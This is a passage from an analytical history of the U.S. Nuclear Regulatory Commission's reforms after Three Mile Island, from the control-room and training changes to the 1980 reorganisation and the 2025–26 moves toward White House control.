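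The Special Inquiry Group commissioned the Essex Corporation, a Virginia firm specialising in human factors engineering, to examine the control room and the crew's performance. In the resulting report, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) went through roughly the first two and a half hours of the accident. For each step, they worked out what an operator needed to know and do, and whether the panels, procedures and training supported him. They also checked the panels against established human engineering principles, of the kind military equipment designers already followed, and compared the control room with those at other plants of about the same age.

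Malone and colleagues found that the designers had not planned the control room around the operators' role, especially in an emergency, or worked out what information each task required. As a result, they left out some critical readings, put others where the crew could not see them quickly, and surrounded the useful ones with information the crew did not need. This layout increased the operators' workload and their chances of making a mistake. The emergency procedures gave them no systematic way to diagnose a problem. Above all, the instruments, training and procedures were inconsistent with one another.

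Their main conclusion was that these inadequacies, not deficiencies in the operators, caused the human errors. This goes further than Rogovin and Frampton did, and further than the method allows. A task analysis can show that a control room makes mistakes more likely, but not how a given crew would have done in a better one, and nobody tested that. The crew at Davis-Besse made the same mistake, but the two crews had similar training as well as similar reactors, so their shared mistake does not show whether bad displays or bad training caused it. The distinction hardly mattered for the inquiry, since the NRC could require changes to both.

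The accident also drew attention to how little data existed on human error compared with failures of pumps and valves, even though Rasmussen's team had shown that human error contributed heavily to the risk. According to the NRC's *Analysis and Dissemination of Operating Experience*, the agency's researchers responded with a data bank on human reliability in 1982 and a handbook for estimating error rates in 1983.

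Rogovin and Frampton wanted the NRC to set standards for displays, and the NRC went on to require substantial changes. Utilities had to install an indicator showing the relief valve's actual position, review their control rooms against human factors guidelines, and add a single display of the most important safety readings. Pressurized water reactors also got instruments that warn when the vessel has too little water. Most of these changes were additions to existing control rooms, because rebuilding one in a working plant is slow and expensive.

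### An engineer in command

Rogovin and Frampton's most ambitious proposal for the control room was to put an engineer in charge of every shift. Operators had usually been promoted from lower positions, often after service in the nuclear navy, and few had degrees. Rogovin and Frampton thought the person with authority to give orders should understand the plant's physics well enough to recognise an accident that no procedure described.

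After the accident, the NRC's staff proposed adding only an adviser. This "shift technical advisor" would be an engineer who was on site to help assess any accident and otherwise studied operating experience. The staff reconsidered the plan after the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards commented on it, but decided that an adviser was still the best short-term way to get both jobs done, because utilities could hire advisers much faster than they could turn engineers into experienced shift supervisors.

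A supervisor can ignore an adviser. The adviser may also spend months with nothing urgent to do, then have only a few minutes to understand a plant he has hardly touched. Putting an engineer in command avoids these problems, but a degree does not teach anyone how a particular plant behaves, and good engineers may not want to work nights for years. Requiring a degree would also block the most experienced operators from promotion. A graduate trained on the same simulator might still have misread the pressurizer gauge.

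The NRC at first favoured a separate adviser, then moved some way towards Rogovin and Frampton's position. Under a policy of October 1985, a utility could keep its separate adviser or give the role to one of the shift's senior operators. A senior operator in that role needed a suitable bachelor's degree or a professional engineer's licence, according to the NRC's *Issue 134*. In the letter that accompanied its *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986), the NRC encouraged the combined role, "with the eventual goal of the Shift Supervisor serving in the dual role". It also encouraged utilities that kept a separate adviser to have him rotate with the shift, read the logs and attend handovers, which suggests that some advisers had been doing none of these things.

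The commissioners considered requiring senior operators to have a degree, but in 1989 they decided to encourage education instead. Many plants chose to put an engineer in command, but the NRC never required it. The latest rules are looser still. The NRC published Part 53, a new licensing route, on 30 March 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a plant's staffing plan must describe how engineering expertise will be available to the shift in a situation outside its procedures and training, but the engineer does not have to be in charge.

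### The industry institute and the certification of training

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in Atlanta in December 1979, shortly after the Kemeny Commission called on the industry to police itself better. The institute sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to evaluate each plant, and it circulates lessons from incidents. Its founders reasoned that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so each company had an interest in the competence of the others.

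The institute also took over much of what Rogovin and Frampton had wanted the NRC to do about training. They had asked for NRC certification, but from 1985 the agency relied on the institute's accreditation of training programmes. Congress had told the NRC in 1982 to set training requirements, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a policy statement did not satisfy that instruction. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993, but utilities could still meet it through accreditation. The NRC kept responsibility for the operators' licensing examinations, and in 1987 it changed its rules so that candidates would take one part of the test on a simulator that reproduces their own plant.

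Peer pressure of this kind probably influences things that are hard for a regulator to write into a rule, such as whether a plant's managers take training seriously. But the institute's evaluations are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold its copies of the institute's reports from the public, so outsiders largely have to trust that the system works.

### The rise and closure of the data office

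The report called for an office to analyse operating data, but the NRC already had one by the time the report appeared. The commissioners approved the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in July 1979, and an interim office opened in October. Michelson became its director. The commissioners made the office independent of the staff who licensed and inspected plants, but told those staff to keep analysing events themselves. Callan describes this duplication as deliberate.

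Reporting also improved. In 1983 the NRC replaced its patchwork of event-reporting requirements with a single rule. By then the industry institute had taken over a database of component failures, to which utilities contributed voluntarily. In 1981 the institute signed an agreement with the NRC to share evaluations. The NRC began exchanging incident reports with foreign regulators in 1980, an arrangement that would have covered the incident at Beznau.

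The NRC closed the office in March 1999, twenty years after the accident. Joseph Callan, then the agency's senior manager, had proposed this the previous October to save money, expecting to save about ten full-time posts by cutting overheads and duplicated work. He argued that the case for a separate office was weaker than in 1979 because event reporting, inspection and communication with the plants had all improved, and the industry institute now had its own independent capability. The commissioners agreed, but Hoyle's *Staff Requirements* records that they wanted the analysis to remain "independent of licensing functions". Most of it went to the research office, which did not issue licences. The office's other work, such as technical training and incident response, went elsewhere, and the NRC's *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999) lists five offices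 that shared what was left.

Callan's case was reasonable, but it relied on the industry institute, which the utilities own and fund, to make up for a loss of independence inside the government. The savings also came partly from cutting analysis. His plan gave the research office 30 posts for operating experience in 1999 and 24 the year after.

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. A task force concluded that the damage was preventable. One reason it gave, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, was that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience.

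The case for blaming the closure of the data office is weak. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) compare the office's 80-odd posts with only 2.5 then assigned to operating experience in the research office. This comparison is unfair because more than half of the old office's posts were in training and incident response, and 2.5 is so far below Callan's 24 that it may count a narrower kind of work. The leak had also probably begun in the mid-1990s, when the office was still open, and there had been two cases of such corrosion in 1987. The same notes mention about 70 event reports of boric acid leaks and cracks known since the 1970s, and an independent office had been available to connect these for most of that time.

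The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Lessons Learned* reports that senior managers accepted all but two. They sorted the accepted recommendations into four groups, one of which dealt with assessing operating experience and using it in training.

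## Why the report called the NRC unmanaged, and how its remedies differed from Kemeny's

The inspector James Creswell took his worries about Davis-Besse to two commissioners because he could not get his superiors to act on them. Rogovin and Frampton thought the trouble went well beyond those superiors. They wrote that the NRC was not so much badly managed as "not managed at all", and they meant this fairly literally, because no single official could tell the main offices what to work on first and make them do it.

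The President appointed five commissioners, each with one vote. The chairman had the title of principal executive officer but could settle little of importance without the votes of two colleagues. Lee Gossick, the executive director for operations, ranked below the commissioners. The 1974 act that created the NRC also set up its offices for reactor licensing, research and nuclear materials, and it did not let the executive director stop the heads of those offices from going straight to the commissioners. An office head who disliked an instruction could go over Gossick's head, so in practice Gossick coordinated the offices and had no real authority over them.

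The commissioners did not fill the gap. They were the final judges in contested licensing cases, and to stay impartial they avoided discussing a plant with the staff reviewing it. This made them remote from the agency's main work. The Kemeny Commission found that the commissioners were unsure of their role.

The Kemeny Commission complained that the NRC's top management sat in Washington while most employees worked several miles away in the Maryland suburbs of Bethesda and Silver Spring, which made it harder to exchange ideas. It concluded that the NRC had no well-thought-out, integrated system for assuring safety. It also found that insiders and outsiders had repeatedly studied the agency's faults in depth, with very little sign that the studies had led to improvement.

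This arrangement worked tolerably for licensing, where each application had a schedule and a utility pressing for an answer, but badly for problems that many plants shared, such as a misleading pressurizer gauge. Inspectors might see such a problem first, but reviewers in another office had to analyse it and someone else had to write to the plants. No applicant was waiting for the result. The NRC called these problems "generic", and the Kemeny Commission suspected that the label made it easier to put off a hard decision.

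An engineer could still raise a concern himself, but many of the staff expected open dissent to harm their careers. That expectation keeps people quiet even if it is mistaken. It does more damage in an agency with weak central management, because an engineer whose supervisor rejects a concern has nobody else whose job is to hear it.

### Three recommendations in one morning

On Friday 30 March 1979, two days after the accident began, the NRC's response centre in Bethesda misinterpreted a radiation reading. At about eight in the morning, after an operator had vented gas from a tank, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem per hour just above the plant's ventilation stack. Staff in Bethesda had been estimating what a release might do to people nearby, and one of them had just calculated a dose rate of 1,200 millirem per hour on the ground when word of the helicopter reading arrived. The match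 was a coincidence, but the staff took the reading as confirmation, even though the gas was far more concentrated directly above the stack than it would be in the nearest town.

Pennsylvania then received three recommendations:

- At about 9:15 Harold Collins, an NRC official in Bethesda, telephoned the state's emergency director and recommended evacuating people downwind of the plant, out to ten miles.
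- Shortly after ten Governor Richard Thornburgh reached the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that no evacuation was necessary but that people downwind within five miles should stay indoors for a while.
- At about 11:40 Hendrie apologised for the first recommendation. Thornburgh asked about pregnant women and small children, and Hendrie agreed that they should leave the area.

By then the state's emergency director had told the local county to expect an evacuation order within minutes, and the county's own director had warned people on the radio. The state's radiation experts, who knew the readings on the ground, thought an evacuation unnecessary but had trouble getting through on jammed telephone lines to say so. In the commissioners' discussion that morning, Hendrie compared himself and the governor to a couple of blind men making decisions.

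The Kemeny Commission was no less critical of the NRC's response to these events. It found that the NRC had reacted "in an atmosphere of uncertainty" and taken "ill-defined" actions, as Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported.

The agency's structure caused the contradiction in its evacuation advice, because senior staff in one building had advised Pennsylvania to move thousands of people without consulting the chairman in another. But it did not cause the bad information behind that advice. A single administrator would have depended on the same telephone lines and the same misunderstood reading, and might have ordered the evacuation with more authority. The best time to move people had in any case been Wednesday morning, when the core was melting and nobody in Washington knew it.

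The next few days support both views. President Carter asked for one senior official at the plant, and Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor licensing, arrived that Friday afternoon. The governor and the press now had one person to ask, and the confusion over evacuation eased. But over the weekend NRC engineers in Bethesda feared that hydrogen trapped in the reactor vessel might soon explode, while colleagues at the site thought, correctly, that this was impossible for lack of oxygen. They were still arguing when Carter visited on Sunday. Putting Denton in charge had given the NRC a spokesman, but it had not helped him judge which of his engineers were right.

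### One administrator and a safety board

Rogovin and Frampton wanted to replace the commission with an executive branch agency headed by a single administrator appointed by the President. The administrator could set priorities, move staff between offices and dismiss a director who ignored instructions. Congress and the public would also know whom to blame, which is difficult when five people make decisions together and someone else is supposed to carry them out.

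The Rogovin report also recommended a Nuclear Safety Board outside the agency to investigate accidents and judge the NRC's performance, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. A permanent board would have spared the NRC from improvising an outside inquiry after the next accident.

One of the three main arguments for keeping the commission was that five members bring diverse views to questions with no purely technical answer, such as how safe is safe enough. Rogovin and Frampton thought this diversity had left the NRC without clear direction, and that an administrator could listen to many opinions without giving each of them a vote. Their answer is good for everyday management but weaker for rules and policy, where a dissenting commissioner can publish reasons, while a dissenting adviser may lose the argument in private.

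The commission's defenders also valued its visibility, since commissioners deliberate and vote in public. Supporters of a single administrator replied that one accountable head would be more visible than five people who could each blame the others. The two sides seem to have meant different things by visibility. A single administrator makes it clearer who decided, while a commission makes it easier to see how the decision was reached and what the objections were.

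The most serious worry was that a President might appoint a single, strongly pro-nuclear head, with no colleagues to resist. Rogovin and Frampton relied on the Safety Board to expose a regulator who neglected safety. They could also point out that five commissioners had not prevented the complacency of the 1970s. But a board that can only investigate and publish cannot stop a bad decision, and it would probably notice one fairly late. The Kemeny Commission added a different safeguard by having an appeal board, rather than the administrator, make the final decision on contested licences.

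The General Accounting Office concluded in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* that a commission was better for deciding policy, but that if Congress kept one, it should strengthen the chairman to run daily operations. This separated two jobs that both inquiries had wanted to give to one person. It fits the evidence better than abolishing the commission does, since most of what Rogovin and Frampton had documented was a failure to run the agency, and little of it concerned how the commissioners voted on policy.

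### Where the two inquiries differed

The Rogovin and Kemeny inquiries agreed on the diagnosis, both blaming an attitude that reactors were already safe enough. The Kemeny Commission traced the accident mainly to "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as quoted in the American Institute of Physics's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Both inquiries wanted a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission wanted the administrator to come from outside the NRC and serve a substantial term that did not coincide with the President's, though the President could dismiss the administrator at any time. It also suggested writing many of its measures into statute, because the existing law gave too little direction.

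They differed more in their other proposals.

| Subject | Kemeny Commission | Rogovin and Frampton | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Committee of up to 15, including governors and members of the public | Independent Nuclear Safety Board to investigate accidents | Temporary committee, 1980–81 |
| Evacuation plans | Approved state plan before a new plant could operate | Workable plan as a condition for existing plants too | NRC rule of 1980 covering both |
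| Moratorium on licences | None, after close votes | None | Licensing resumed in 1980 |
| National operating company | No proposal | A company to run plants for utilities that lacked the competence | Never created |
| One-stage licensing | Allowed where the design was complete enough | The normal procedure | NRC rule of 1989 |
| Public money for citizen challengers | No proposal | Yes | Congress prohibited it |
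| Risk assessment | More study of accident probabilities and consequences | Regular use in safety reviews | Gradual adoption |

A proposed moratorium on new construction drew most of the attention in 1979. Several members of the Kemeny Commission wanted it to last until the NRC had reformed, but no version won the required seven of twelve votes, to the industry's relief. The commission instead asked the NRC to decide case by case, after checking each applicant's competence and the local emergency plans.

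The oversight bodies would have done different work. Kemeny's committee was to review the performance of the agency and the industry and report at least once a year to the President and Congress. As a broad group of governors and citizens meeting from time to time, it would have been well placed to ask whether the NRC's priorities made sense to people outside the field, but it could hardly have examined a relief valve's history in detail. Rogovin and Frampton intended their Safety Board for that sort of work. Carter set up a small version of Kemeny's committee in March 1980 under Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a former member of the Kemeny Commission. It lapsed the following year. Congress never created the Safety Board, and since 1985 the NRC has sent its own teams to investigate the most serious events.

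On evacuation, the reports differed mainly on which plants to cover. A condition on new licences does not help people who already live beside a working reactor. The NRC's 1980 rule required plans for the area within about ten miles of every plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency judged state and local governments' plans.

The rule gave those governments a power that neither inquiry seems to have intended. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that no plan could protect people near the Shoreham plant on Long Island and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC licensed Shoreham for full power in 1989 anyway, but by then the utility had agreed with the state to close it. The plant had cost more than five billion dollars and never entered commercial service. Whether this was a success for emergency planning or an abuse of it depends largely on whether the county was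 right that the roads could not handle an evacuation.

Rogovin and Frampton's plan paired one-stage licensing with public funding for objectors. The NRC's old procedure was to issue a construction permit on a preliminary design and an operating licence years later, when the utility had already spent most of the money. Objectors at the second hearing were asking the agency to reject a finished plant. A single hearing on a complete design would let them raise a problem while it was still cheap to fix, but they would need engineers and lawyers from the start, and few citizens' groups could pay for them.

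The industry eventually got single-stage licensing when the NRC created a combined licence in 1989, but the objectors did not get funding. The NRC issued the first two combined licences in February 2012, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to safety changes prompted by Fukushima, and his view would have prevailed if he had run the agency as a single administrator.

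### The 1980 reorganisation

The commissioners opposed a single administrator by four votes to one, though the change would have abolished their own jobs. On 7 December 1979, Carter announced that he was keeping the commission and removing Hendrie as chairman, and he promised a plan to strengthen the chairmanship. The Rogovin report made its case for abolition about seven weeks after he had rejected the idea, which probably explains why it had so little effect on the result.

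The White House fact sheet *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) presented the 27 March plan as fulfilling Carter's December promise. Under *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the commissioners kept control of policy, rulemaking, and orders and adjudications. Most other functions went to the chairman, who became the agency's spokesman and proposed the heads of its main offices for the commission's approval. The executive director would report to the chairman, and the office directors to either the chairman or the executive director.

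Some commissioners objected that the plan gave the chairman too much authority, and that they might lose access to information and the means to hold the chairman to account. The plan partly addressed this concern by letting office heads go directly to any commissioner about a critical safety issue they believed the agency was neglecting. After congressional hearings, Carter (1980) amended the plan on 5 May to make the chairman delegate staff appointments and daily administration to the executive director. This gave the executive director much of the authority that Gossick had lacked.

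The plan dealt most directly with the events of 30 March. In his *Message of the President*, Carter wrote that experience had shown the full commission could not act quickly in an emergency or speak clearly to the authorities and the public. The law had also prevented the commissioners from delegating their emergency powers to one member. The plan transferred all those powers to the chairman, including the power to issue orders and advise state officials. The NRC's regulations, as published by FindLaw, still give the chairman ultimate authority in an emergency at a licensed plant.

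The objecting commissioners' fears came true in 2011. During the Fukushima accident, Jaczko relied on the chairman's emergency powers, although the NRC did not license the Japanese plant. That October his four colleagues, two from each party, complained to the White House that he had withheld information from them and intimidated staff. He denied wrongdoing, and in May 2012 he announced his resignation. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* now requires a chairman to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the emergency powers.

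The scattered offices took longer to fix. The NRC began moving its headquarters staff to a single site in Rockville, Maryland, in 1988.

In *TMI Lessons*, Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that both inquiries missed the point because they rearranged the organisation chart and left the bureaucratic incentives alone. A regulator gets the blame for an accident but little credit for cheap electricity, and a single administrator would face the same incentive. Devanney is right that the structural proposals did not address this. But the NRC's problem in 1979 was that it failed to act on engineers' warnings, and a clearer chain of command was a reasonable remedy for that.

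### Independence from the President

Both inquiries had treated closeness to the President as an advantage because it would make someone answerable for safety. Keeping the commission preserved more distance from the President, since commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law listed only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing them.

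President Trump brought the NRC under closer White House control in 2025. In February he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, reorganise, and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without citing any of the statutory grounds for removal.

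The revision includes a 553-page licensing proposal, published in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC also proposed to drop the principle that plants must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes that the principle is fifty years old and that countries around the world have adopted it. A further overhaul of the licensing and oversight rules followed in September. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the President's order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. By late October the NRC had finalised its first major reactor rule under the order.

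The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the idea that the agency has lost its autonomy. He argued in June that "independence does not mean isolation" and that growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026, *Independence does not mean isolation*). Speed and independence are compatible in principle. Rogovin and Frampton themselves wanted a more efficient licensing process, and an elected President has a fair claim to decide how much the country should value new reactors. It is less clear whether the NRC could still refuse if the White House wanted something the agency's engineers thought unsafe, since commissioners who have seen a colleague lose his job without a stated cause have reason to be careful.

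Defenders of the commission had long argued that five members would protect the agency from a single head who strongly favoured nuclear power. These events showed that the commission protected the agency less than they had hoped, since a President was able to change its direction without abolishing the commission. The events also exposed a weakness in the case against a commission. Rogovin and Frampton accepted more presidential control on the understanding that an independent board would watch the regulator, but the NRC is now under that control and has no such board.

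Congress has done some of that watching. In a letter to Nieh of 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. The committee supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of the changes on safety and independent oversight. It asked what part the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had played in the rulemakings and requested the non-concurrences, the formal objections that NRC employees file when they disagree with a document the agency is about to issue.
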